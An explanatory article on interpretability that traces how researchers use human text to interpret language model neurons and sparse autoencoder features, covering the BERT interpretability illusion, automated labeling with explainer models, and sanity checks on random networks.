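# Human text as a guide to what language models represent

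## How human text gives a way into a model's internals

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside neural networks, the kind of program behind most present-day AI. A large language model, the sort of network that runs a chat assistant, takes in text and produces more text, computing very long lists of numbers in between. Nobody chose what those numbers should stand for. Developers design the training process but not the mechanisms that come out of it, which they almost never understand (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Interpreters have one large advantage, because the model's input and output are text that people also understand. The human-text anchor is this fact used as evidence for what a model's internal states mean.

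People work out what a signal means from its context. A slip of paper with "12" on it gives a price in a shop and a room number in a hotel. If the sender is a complete stranger, the reader has no independent knowledge of the context to use as an anchor and has to infer the context from the signals too. Each guess about meaning then depends on a guess about context, which itself depends on other guesses about meaning.

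People who decipher ancient scripts often face this circle. For about fourteen centuries, nobody could read Egyptian hieroglyphs. In 1799, French soldiers in Egypt found the Rosetta Stone, which carries the same decree from 196 BC in hieroglyphs, a second Egyptian script and Greek. Scholars could read the Greek, so they knew what the hieroglyphs had to be about before they could read them. In 1822, Jean-François Champollion, who also knew Coptic, the latest form of the Egyptian language, worked out how the signs recorded sounds.

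Linear A, the script of the Minoans of Bronze Age Crete, has no such stone. According to Ars Technica's *What happens when you put AI to work deciphering lost languages?* (2026), every deciphered ancient language had an anchor, usually a bilingual text or a known relative, and Linear A has neither. Scholars can guess the pronunciation of much of it, because about 60 of its signs recur in Linear B, a later script that they can read, but they don't know what the words meant. In June 2026 Tom Di Mino, a self-taught AI engineer, claimed to have deciphered Linear A as an extinct Semitic language. AI Clambake's *AI Engineer Claims to Have Cracked Linear A* (2026), written by an acquaintance of his, reported that linguists at Rutgers and Cambridge were reviewing the claim.

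Linear B itself is a more awkward case, since it had no bilingual text either. Alice Kober and Michael Ventris studied where its signs stood in words and how they changed, but Ventris did not conclude that the language must be Greek until 1952. A decipherer can therefore learn a lot from patterns inside the signals, but Ventris still needed a known language to turn those patterns into "shepherd" and "goldsmith". Judson notes in *The Undeciphered Signs of Linear B* that nearly a sixth of the signs still have no secure sound value.

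Without an anchor, the main danger is that too many readings will fit. In November 2026 the data scientist Siva Raj announced that he and a collaborator, using the AI assistant Claude, could read nearly two-thirds of the inscriptions in the Indus script, which come from the Bronze Age cities of Pakistan and northwest India. Their method matched signs to words in three candidate languages, and Old Tamil fitted best. National Geographic's *Has Indus Script Really Been Cracked?* (2026) reports that a critic, Harsha Garlapati, then ran Japanese through the same code and got a reading of a seal the pair had already read.

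The American philosopher W. V. Quine took this difficulty further in 1960 with a thought experiment about a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit". The linguist can test this by asking "gavagai?" in front of other things and watching for assent. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached rabbit parts and a brief stage in the life of a rabbit, so pointing can't show which of these the word means. Asking "is this the same gavagai as that one?" would help, but the linguist would first have to guess how the language expresses sameness. Quine's claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard van Orman Quine* explains, was that more than one translation may be correct, not that translation is impossible. His test of success was whether the two sides could deal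 with each other smoothly and predictably. Sharkey and colleagues set a rather similar test for understanding a network, which is whether we know enough about its mechanisms to predict its behavior or to get some other practical use out of the knowledge.

### One sentence through a language model

Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a page from a course on model internals, uses the example "Miles Davis plays the". The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the next step, called embedding, it uses a table to look up each token's vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

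The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two working parts. Attention carries information between positions, so that the vector at "the" can take in something from "Miles Davis". The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately, and its individual units are what researchers usually mean by a language model's neurons. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds something to it:

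x₀ = embed(token)

x₁ = x₀ + attention₁(x₀) + MLP₁(x₀)

x₂ = x₁ + attention₂(x₁) + MLP₂(x₁)

and so on up the stack. (This is slightly simplified. Attention also draws on the vectors at earlier positions, and in many models the MLP reads the vector after attention has added to it.) The running vector at each position, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token.

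After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all tokens. In the Northeastern example, the model's prediction after "the" is "trumpet". To generate longer text, the model selects a token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure.

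A language model has a fixed place for each token only at its input and output. The embedding table has one row per token and the unembedding gives one score per token, but the numbers computed in between need not correspond to anything with a name.

### Neurons, features and sparse autoencoders

Early interpretability researchers looked for meaning in single neurons, partly following the example of neuroscience. They found that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things.

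The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties than it has dimensions, which it can do as long as each property is rarely present. Suppose a model has just two numbers to represent three properties, A, B and C. It can give each property an arrow in the plane, with the arrows 120 degrees apart: A is (1, 0), B is (−0.5, 0.87) and C is (−0.5, −0.87). To check for a property, we measure how far the current vector points along its arrow and count zero or less as absent. When only B is present, the reading is 1 for B and −0.5 for the other two, so the check correctly finds only B. When all three are present, the arrows cancel and the check finds nothing, which is why the properties need to be rare. The first number is 1 for A and −0.5 for both B and C, so someone who looks only at that "neuron" cannot tell B from C, even though the two numbers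 together distinguish them.

On this view, interpreters study directions in the space of activations rather than individual neurons. They call a direction a feature when they take it to stand for one property of the input or of the coming output. But Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, and that superposition may turn out to be only a useful picture.

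Finding the directions is a job for a sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small second network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a few active features out of a very large set. Given an activation x, the encoder computes a strength for every feature, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then adds up the feature directions d in proportion to those strengths:

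x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + c

The SAE learns W, b, c and the directions. In a common version, training reduces the sum of two penalties, one for the distance between x and its reconstruction x̂ and one for the total strength of the active features. The second penalty pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features are active on any one token. Many of these features look interpretable when people read the text that activates them.

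The rebuilt activations lose a good deal of information. In one test that Sharkey and colleagues cite, researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's compute. The features also depend on the text used to train the SAE, so human text shapes the results before anyone looks at an example. SAEs trained on general text mostly had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations did.

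### Where human text touches the model

An interpreter with a feature, or a neuron, or some other component in hand can bring human text to bear at three points.

The simplest way to use human text is as input. Researchers run a large corpus through the model, record how strongly a component responds at each token, and read the passages that produce the strongest responses, called the maximally activating examples. If these all concern rabbits, "rabbits" is a fair first guess at what the component represents, but it might instead respond to pets, children's stories, or the spelling of the word. This is a milder version of Quine's problem. His linguist could not settle the question by more pointing, but researchers can settle theirs with more text, such as passages about hares, the French "lapin", or a story about a rabbit that never uses the word. A worse problem is that people are good at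 finding themes. Sharkey and colleagues warn that top examples often yield a plausible explanation even for an arbitrarily chosen direction.

An interpreter can also study the text a model produces by checking which tokens a component makes more likely, for instance with vocabulary projection, which reads an internal vector as a ranked list of tokens. Evidence from inputs shows what causes a component to respond, while evidence from outputs shows what the response does, and the two can differ. A component could reasonably respond to "Miles Davis" and promote "trumpet", in which case neither phrase alone would be a good name for it. Output evidence has limits too, because the simplest projections capture only a component's direct effect on the output and miss its effects through later layers.

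The third source is description, where a language model, sometimes one trained for the purpose, turns an activation into sentences. A sentence can express far more than a list of tokens, but it is harder to check because language models write fluently whether or not the activation supports what they write. Sharkey and colleagues review several studies that found that even the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before an answer is not entirely faithful to the process that produced the answer.

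Unlike Champollion or Quine's linguist, interpreters of a model can change the internal state they are studying. In a causal intervention, the researcher alters an internal vector and checks whether the output changes as the interpretation predicts. For example, one can take activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is", insert them into a run on "the capital of France is", and see whether the output changes from "Paris" to "Rome". If it does, the inserted activations carry whatever distinguishes the two answers. The result gives no information about what the two runs have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a city. An intervention can therefore test an interpretation, but it seldom rules out every alternative.

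The anchor also has a more basic limit. The Greek and Egyptian texts on the Rosetta Stone are versions of one decree, written by people who lived in the same country and knew the same king. An activation halfway up a language model is a step in a calculation that begins and ends in words, not a version of the input sentence. Although people and the model share the text, the ways they get from one piece of text to the next may have nothing in common.

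Models probably often reach their answers differently from the way people do. Sharkey and colleagues cite a model one-hundredth the size of GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, that beats people at predicting the next token, so what people do when they read isn't quite the task these models are trained on. Image models rely more on surface texture than people do, and may recognize an elephant more by its hide than by its shape. A small network that learned clock arithmetic, in which 9 plus 5 makes 2, used sines and cosines rather than carrying and wrapping around as a person might. Researchers understood its method only after they had analyzed the network's internals.

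### Concepts without a word

If the routes differ, some of what a model represents will have no ready name. That can mean quite different things.

Often a concept lacks a word only because nobody has needed one. "The day after a public holiday" is a clear idea that English expresses with a phrase, and anyone who knows trigonometry can understand the clock-arithmetic network's method. An interpretability method that returns single tokens may miss such a concept or return a loosely related word, while a sentence or a formula would describe it.

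Other concepts are hard to describe, but people can learn them from examples. Parents can tell their identical twins apart at a glance but may be unable to explain how. A stranger who sees enough labeled photographs can learn to do it too, without being able to state a rule. If a model has concepts like this, an interpreter could teach them to people with well-chosen examples, then test those people on new ones.

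Some concepts may also be beyond people, no matter how well they are described or how many examples people see, perhaps because they depend on more quantities at once than anyone can keep in mind. This possibility is by far the hardest to test, because when both description and teaching fail, the fault may lie with the teacher, the examples or the tool that picked out the feature. Even if a machine can do something people cannot, its concepts may still be ones people can learn. AI systems predict protein shapes well, for example, though nobody can work out a protein's shape by reading its sequence. Sharkey and colleagues take this as a reason to hope that people could learn new biology from what those systems represent.

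Evidence about concepts beyond human grasp must therefore be indirect. Some of it may lie in what current tools leave out. A simple linear function of the original activation predicts much of what an SAE fails to reconstruct, so the missing part has structure. Nobody yet knows how much of that structure a person could understand.

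## BERT neurons whose meaning changed with the test sentences

Researchers usually name a neuron by reading the text that activates it most strongly. The best-known warning about this method comes from research on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole sentence at once, and Google trained it to fill in missing words. It has 12 layers, and its vectors have 768 numbers each.

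With maximally activating examples, a researcher sorts a corpus by how strongly each sentence activates a neuron, reads the top ten or so sentences and names the neuron after whatever they share. The model determines only the order of the sentences, and the rest comes from human text that the researcher already understands. The corpus therefore limits what the researcher can find. For example, nobody can find a rabbit neuron using a corpus with no sentences about rabbits. *DUNE* (2026) notes of the same procedure in image models that the choice of dataset defines which concepts anyone can extract.

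Oba, Yoshinaga and Toyoda (2021), in *Exploratory Model Analysis Using Data-Driven Neuron Representations*, fed BERT 82 million sentences from six corpora and kept the top 10,000 for each neuron. For one neuron, 82.2% of the top sentences came from social media, which made up only about 2% of the pool, and words like "lol" and "haha" were common in them. They called it the Social Media neuron. They named another the Noun neuron because nouns made up 91.7% of the words in its top sentences, against 27.7% in the corpora overall. But those sentences averaged under four words, as did the top sentences of a third neuron, which they called the Short sentence neuron. Nouns made up 67.5% of the words in that neuron's top sentences, so either name would fit either neuron fairly well.

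### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, kept four corpora separate: 164,246 questions from Quora, 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 sentences from Wikipedia at large and 198,085 sentences from online novels. BERT places a special marker before every sentence, and they represented each sentence by the final-layer vector at that marker. A "neuron" in their paper is one of the 768 numbers in this vector, not a unit inside an MLP.

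On the Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. It looked like a neuron for song titles, or perhaps for the grammar of such questions. On the question-answering sentences, the top examples were about Everton football club planning a stadium in June 2006, an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in September 1940, and the band Queen signing a contract in August 2010. Only the last involves music, and the more obvious pattern is that all three sentences open with a date. In the novels, the top sentences had characters taking a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket and a walkie-talkie out of a coat. All these results came from the same model, with no further training in between.

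To see how common this was, the researchers had people annotate sets of ten sentences. Some sets came from the top of a neuron's ranking and some were random. Others came from the top of a ranking by a random direction, which gives each sentence vector x the score

v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + v₇₆₈x₇₆₈

with random weights v. (Neuron 221 is the special case where v₂₂₁ is 1 and every other weight is 0.) Two annotators read each set. They knew which corpus it came from but not whether it was a top ten or a random ten.

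| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed | Average number of sentences fitting a pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron's ranking (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top of a random direction's ranking (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

The samples are small, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the paper gives no confidence intervals, but the gap between 14% and 80% is far too wide for that to matter much. The first two rows show that people found patterns in arbitrary directions about as often as in neurons, so a pattern in a neuron's top ten is very weak evidence that the neuron is special. The patterns also differed between corpora, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four.

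### Why the readings came apart

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer a mostly geometric explanation. Suppose each sentence is a town, each set of test sentences is a country, and the neuron measures how far north a town lies. The ten northernmost towns in Spain are rainy places on the Atlantic coast. Norway's are Arctic harbors, and Australia's are hot tropical settlements around Cape York. Someone who saw only these lists might decide the neuron meant rain, then cold, then heat. An arbitrary direction such as east-southeast would produce patterns just as easily, because towns at the far edge of a country tend to be near one another, and neighboring towns have a lot in common.

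BERT's sentence vectors for the four corpora lie in different regions of the space, so a linear classifier could usually identify which corpus a sentence came from. Each corpus contains only a small part of the range of English sentences that people could write. Within a region, sentences with similar content have vectors that are close together.

The researchers tested whether this closeness explained the patterns. For each direction, they compared the distances among the top ten sentences with the distances from each of those sentences to its ten closest neighbors in the whole corpus. On a scale where 1 means the two sets of distances match exactly, directions with a pattern averaged 0.026 and directions without one averaged 0.010. The difference is statistically clear, but both scores are very low, so the result seems to be weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that the patterns arise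 primarily from local geometry.

A few unusual sentences also appeared in the top ten for many neurons. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared for 56 different neurons. Yet the illusion persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 10%. The annotators also accounted for part of the illusion, since the most generous one found nearly three times as many patterns per direction as the strictest.

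None of this means that BERT's directions are meaningless. The paper distinguishes three ways in which the model might represent a concept, and the map has an example of each:

- A global concept becomes more common along one direction wherever you start. June days get longer as you go north in every country.
- A dataset-level concept follows a direction only within one corpus's region. Going north makes it hotter in Australia but colder in Norway.
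- A local concept forms a cluster with no direction attached. Basque speakers are concentrated in one area, but no compass bearing leads to more and more Basque.

To look for global concepts, Bolukbasi and colleagues took 915 tokens that were reasonably common in all four corpora. They divided each corpus into five equal groups by a neuron's response and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. Five groups can fall in 120 orders, of which two are steady, so 1.7% of neuron-token pairs would pass by chance. In each corpus, between 23% and 30% passed, but only 1.9% passed in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce (about one pair in 13 million, if the corpora were independent), so some directions do seem to hold globally. But most of the trends that passed in one corpus failed in at least one other.

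The tokens that passed most often were also ordinary ones: the quotation mark, "can", "is", "are" and "was". A person reading ten sentences about songs would be unlikely to count them. Even a direction with a real global meaning can be hard to spot by reading its top ten sentences, because it may combine several concepts. If it combined ten, those sentences might contain one example of each and look random.

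### Writing the input instead of finding it

If the problem comes from the corpora, one might instead construct the input that excites a neuron most. This works fairly well for image models. A program starts with random pixels, calculates how a small change to each one would affect the neuron's response, makes the changes that increase it, and repeats. *Feature Visualization* (2017) used this approach to show what the parts of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, respond to at each layer. A pixel can change gradually from green to red, and every intermediate step is still a viewable picture. Even so, researchers usually have to steer the process toward natural-looking pictures, or it produces unrecognizable patterns that excite the neuron.

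Words have no such in-between steps. Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to get around this by feeding BERT a weighted blend of tokens. The weights were softmax(s/t), where s is a list of adjustable scores, one per token, and t is a temperature. At a high temperature the blend includes many tokens. As the temperature falls, nearly all the weight shifts onto one.

Each run started from one of the neuron's top ten corpus sentences, so the search should at least have been able to match the corpus, but often it couldn't. One successful run raised the response from 0.0436 to 0.0570 but turned the sentence into gibberish. In another run, "hands" would have excited the neuron more than any other word at one position, but the search had given it a low weight early on and ended up choosing among the word pieces "pile", "gas" and "gles". One neuron responded strongly to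 "for" but hardly at all to the tokens most similar to it, so the search had no gradual increase in response to follow.

The search worked better when it aimed to reproduce the activations of a whole layer instead of exciting a single neuron. It then recovered much of the original sentence, especially from the early layers, and some of its mistakes were close in meaning, such as "venues" for "sites". A layer's full set of activations evidently constrains the text much more than a single neuron's activation does.

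Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, dropped the requirement that the input be real words. For each of 924 neurons, they optimized a free vector in the position of a single word. On average, these vectors produced a response of 42.5, while the best real word in BERT's vocabulary produced 1.28, about 3% as much.

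Nobody can read a free vector, so the researchers looked for the word nearest to each one. The average cosine similarity between a vector and its nearest word was 0.124, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For comparison, "sofa" and "couch" score 0.67, and "sofa" and "unit" score 0.15. For one neuron, the three nearest words were "swollen", "triassic" and "skate". For 99.7% of the neurons, the nearest word wasn't the word that activated the neuron most.

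Baeumel and colleagues conclude that single neurons in BERT do not encode words, and that word-based interpretations of these neurons are unfaithful. The second claim is hard to judge from these numbers, because BERT never receives such vectors in normal use, and a neuron's response to them may have little to do with what it does when BERT processes a sentence. Baeumel and colleagues also note that the vectors could be adversarial inputs, the textual counterpart of those unrecognizable pictures.

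Groups of neurons did better. The researchers picked a word, found the 250 neurons it excited most relative to each neuron's maximum, and optimized an input for all of them together. The original word was the nearest word to the optimized input 67% of the time, but never when they used only ten neurons. They admit that choosing the neurons by the word looks circular, but the result shows that the method can find a word when enough relevant neurons are included.

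*Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) introduced readable synthetic text that activates chosen neurons. Its search method works with actual tokens and favors text to which a language model assigns high probability. In Pythia-12B, an open language model, the search found a neuron that responds to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple". Finding the misspelling in existing text would have required scanning a large corpus. This interpretation of the neuron holds only for activations above about 5, because many unrelated prompts produce weaker ones.

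*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) applied the idea to SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Synthetic prompts that activated a feature more than its best corpus example were overwhelmingly interpretable to human raters, and penalizing unnatural text didn't noticeably help. But the raters could see the corpus examples and a written explanation of each feature, so they were judging whether a prompt matched a known pattern, which is easier than naming an unknown one.

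### Checks that interpreters now add

Researchers still rely on maximally activating examples, but with more precautions. *NeuronScope* (2026) draws its passages from both chat conversations and web pages, and counts a neuron's distinct meanings instead of assuming it has only one. Many researchers have also moved from neurons to SAE features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) inspected 50 random neurons and 50 random features in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The neurons typically responded in several unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret than the features.

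A second corpus can show that the name given to a direction is wrong. Whether the model uses the direction at all is a separate causal question, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes, and answering it requires an intervention. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) argued that changing activations along a chosen direction can also create an illusion, in which the output changes as predicted although the model doesn't normally work that way. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) answered that even intuitive and desirable explanations would count as illusions under that paper's definition, and that its practical examples were artifacts of how the method had been trained and evaluated.

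Another precaution is to read examples from the whole range of responses, which is now typical when a language model writes the labels, according to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) ran news stories through a Llama model and looked at a neuron associated mostly with science and technology. Stories near the middle of the neuron's range were about microprocessors, while those near the upper end leaned toward business, with items such as Wi-Fi subscription plans. The strongest examples alone would therefore have suggested a slightly different name.

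Haider and colleagues then tried to erase one category at a time by changing neurons only when their responses fell within that category's range. This did up to 25 percentage points less damage to the other categories than silencing the neurons altogether (14 points in Llama). But they calculated each dataset's ranges from its own texts and labels, so a range that corresponds to "technology" in news stories may correspond to something else in novels or Quora questions.

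## Automated labels for trained and untrained networks

The largest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons, and a single sparse autoencoder can have more than 100,000 features. People can't practically read the top sentences for all of them, so researchers have mostly given this job to another language model since 2023.

To label a feature automatically, researchers show a second model, called the explainer, some of the passages that activate the feature, with the active tokens marked. The explainer writes a short label. A scorer, often the same model, then uses the label to predict where the feature will activate in new text. More accurate predictions give the label a higher score. The annotators in the BERT study only had to find a pattern in ten sentences, whereas a label here has to work on text that the explainer hasn't seen.

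Suppose a feature's top passages are about loaves and baguettes, and the explainer writes "bread". The new text is "Our baker sold warm bread":

| | Our | baker | sold | warm | bread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual response | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Prediction from the label "bread" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

In the original method, simulation scoring, the score is the Pearson correlation between the two rows. Both rows average 2, so we subtract 2 from every number, multiply the pairs, add up the products and divide by the square root of the two sums of squares:

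actual: −2, 2, −2, −2, 4 (sum of squares 32)

predicted: −2, −2, −2, −2, 8 (sum of squares 80)

score = (4 − 4 + 4 + 4 + 32) / √(32 × 80) = 40 / 50.6 ≈ 0.79

A perfect match in shape would score 1, and a prediction unrelated to the response would score about 0. This label left out the baker. If the explainer had written "bread and people who make it", the scorer might have predicted 5 for "baker" and 10 for "bread", raising the score to 0.99. The score does not depend on what the model does with the feature afterwards.

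### From GPT-2's neurons to millions of features

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used GPT-4 to label every neuron in GPT-2. Just over 1,000 labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, and OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-labeled neurons weren't very interesting, and people wrote better labels than GPT-4 did. OpenAI suggested that a neuron might respond to many distinct concepts, or to a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. A low score could result from either of these, or from GPT-4 failing to identify what the neuron responds to, and the score alone doesn't show which.

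*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) re-examined the same labels and found high error rates even among those scored as most confident. Interventions on those neurons also showed little or no causal connection between the neurons and the concepts in their labels.

SAE features were easier to label, but there were far more of them. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, estimated that labeling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods and $1,300 with its own pipeline, which used an open Llama model.

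Part of the saving came from simpler tests. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) replaced the number for every token with yes-or-no questions. In detection, the scorer decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the scorer decides whether the feature activates on those tokens. Given the label "bread", it should accept a mark on "bread" in our sentence and reject one on "sold". Researchers often summarize the answers as the probability that the scorer rates a random correct example above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

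Paulo and colleagues also had people rate 81 labels against 700 passages. The ratings correlated best with fuzzing scores (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). SAE features scored well above neurons on these tests. This looked like good evidence that autoencoders were finding the model's own concepts.

### Features from networks that had learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tried the same procedure on networks with random weights. They used five Pythia models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each one, they trained SAEs on the residual stream of several versions:

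- the ordinary trained model
- the model as it was before any training
- the trained model with random noise in place of every weight, matched to the mean and variance of the original weights
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding left in place
- a control, which was the trained model with a fresh random vector for every token, so that "bread" had a different vector each time it appeared

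Llama 3.1 70B wrote and scored labels for 100 features sampled from each SAE. Trained and random networks got similar fuzzing scores across model sizes and layers, and both sets of scores were far from the control's. Detection scores followed much the same pattern.

The paper plots its average scores as curves, but it also prints individual features from Pythia-6.9B, two from each of eight layers. The averages for those 16 features per version are:

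| Version of Pythia-6.9B | Fuzzing score | Spread over tokens, layers 0–12 | Spread over tokens, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Random, with trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Random throughout | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

With so few features, the gap between 0.85 and 0.87 means nothing. The control's 0.49 is what guessing would give.

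A network that has learned nothing can still have features with good labels, because a feature can respond consistently to one word without any training. Imagine a printing machine that assigns a random color to every English word and prints a newspaper in those colors. A reader would soon notice that one shade of green always marks "vegetables". Similarly, one feature in layer 24 of the fully random network marked "vegetables", and its label, which says that the word appears consistently, scored 0.96. The control is like a machine that picks a new color every time it prints a word, so the reader has no pattern to find.

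The random layers in between need not destroy this pattern. Suppose an activation is x = Dz, where z is a list of properties, nearly all zero, and the columns of D are their directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The same few properties are still active, but their directions are now the columns of WD, and an SAE can be trained to find those directions instead. Transformer layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but Heap and colleagues found in toy experiments that a small random network with a nonlinear step also produced outputs with this sparse structure, and may even have added to it. They left open whether preserving the structure or adding to it explains the results in full-sized models.

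The explainer can also make a feature sound more meaningful than it is. In layer 12 of the random network with trained embeddings, one feature responded to the token "hand". Its label, which begins "References to physical body parts or objects held in the hand", scored 0.92, even though three of the five examples printed with it contain the phrase "on the other hand". A network with random layers has no concept of a body part. The explainer supplied that idea from the usual English meaning of "hand". A readable label with a high score therefore doesn't show that the model has the concept, let alone that it uses it.

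### What did differ

The trained and random networks differed mainly in how widely a feature's activation spread across tokens. The last two columns of the table measure this spread as entropy, which is 0 when a feature responds to only one token and grows as the response spreads over more of them. Entropy rose with depth in the trained model, while the random networks' features still responded mostly to single tokens. For example, one feature in layer 20 of the trained model responded to parts of surnames, including "Dun" in Lena Dunham and "Jolie". Its entropy was 0.64 and its label scored 0.90.

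A wide spread alone proves little, because the control also had one without any pattern. But only the trained model had features that combined a wide spread with a well-predicted response. So Heap and colleagues don't rule out that SAEs find something of interest in trained models, but they object to treating a high average score as proof of it.

In the deepest four of the eight sampled layers, the trained model's features even scored lower on average (0.79) than those of the two random networks (0.90 and 0.88). A feature that always responds to "vegetables" is about as easy to label as a feature can be, so a model can score lower because it has learned something more abstract.

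### How much a score depends on the test

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, restricted the autoencoder rather than changing the language model. In one version, the feature directions stayed at random values and training adjusted only the rest. Versions like this scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They also did as well when the researchers used the features to make targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72), so even an intervention doesn't always show whether an SAE has learned the right directions.

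A label may also not get the same score twice. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored around 250 features per experiment in Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, changing one part of the procedure at a time. On their reliability scale, 1 means that differences between features repeat exactly, and values near 0 mean that they don't repeat.

Simulation scores remained reliable when the labels were reworded, with reliabilities of 0.86 and 0.93 in the two models. Drawing a new random sample of examples from the same corpus reduced reliability to about zero. The ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the ten highest in another no more than expected by chance. For fuzzing scores, rewording the labels alone reduced reliability to 0.24 and 0.27.

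Fuzzing was the main test in Heap and colleagues' random-network study, but van der Ben and colleagues' findings don't overturn its result. The study compared averages over many features, which were much steadier than individual scores. The findings are more worrying for anyone who bases an argument on the labels of a few high-scoring features.

*C²R* (2026) reported more encouraging figures. Its judge, GPT-5-mini, agreed with people 97.3% of the time, and its scores had correlations of 0.81 to 0.94 with those from the larger GPT-5. These figures and the earlier ones can both be right, because even a consistent judge will score a label differently if it is given different examples.

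Some newer methods try to make the test harder or the labels less vague. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* sorts documents into bins by how strongly a feature responds and has the scorer guess each document's bin, so a label that fits only the strongest examples scores poorly. In *Semantic Regexes*, Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025) replaced free-form sentences with a structured language for describing features. Their labels were as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent. Neither change would prevent a single-word feature in a random network from getting a good score.

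### Labels from what a feature does

The tests so far mostly concern the text that activates a feature. Researchers can also base labels on what the model writes when they turn a feature up. Such evidence should be harder to get from a random network, because its output is noise even when its features are changed.

Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of its inputs. Its detection score was only 0.6. In the layer they studied, features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher scores for their effects on the output, so some features that seem meaningless from their inputs may just need a different kind of label.

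Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) compared the usual labels with two kinds built from outputs in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. The first kind starts from the feature's vocabulary projection. For the second, they held the feature at a high value while the model processed 32 random passages, and listed the tokens whose scores changed most. GPT-4o mini turned each list into a label.

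The researchers tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the feature's average response was higher for the first five. For the output test, the researchers generated text while amplifying the feature, then did the same with two random features. A judge had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

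For residual-stream SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, labels based on activating text passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% for labels based on projected tokens and 55% for labels based on tokens from amplification. On the input test, labels based on activating text did better than the other two. When the explainer received both the activating text and the tokens from amplification, its labels passed 67% of input tests and 62% of output tests, better than labels from any single source on either test.

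One feature in the paper shows why the combination helps. It responds mainly to text about business and competition, and amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, these two observations suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would have revealed alone. The researchers also compared the input and projection labels for 100 features that passed both tests. The two labels were similar for 41% of the features and had no clear relation for 13%. For the remaining 46%, the projection label either added a different aspect or gave a more general version of the same concept.

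Output evidence also reduces dependence on a particular corpus, which was a serious problem with BERT. Some SAE features look dead because no text in the corpus activates them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote prompts for 1,850 such features, based on the tokens each one promoted or suppressed. The prompts activated 62% of the residual stream features but only 9% of the MLP features.

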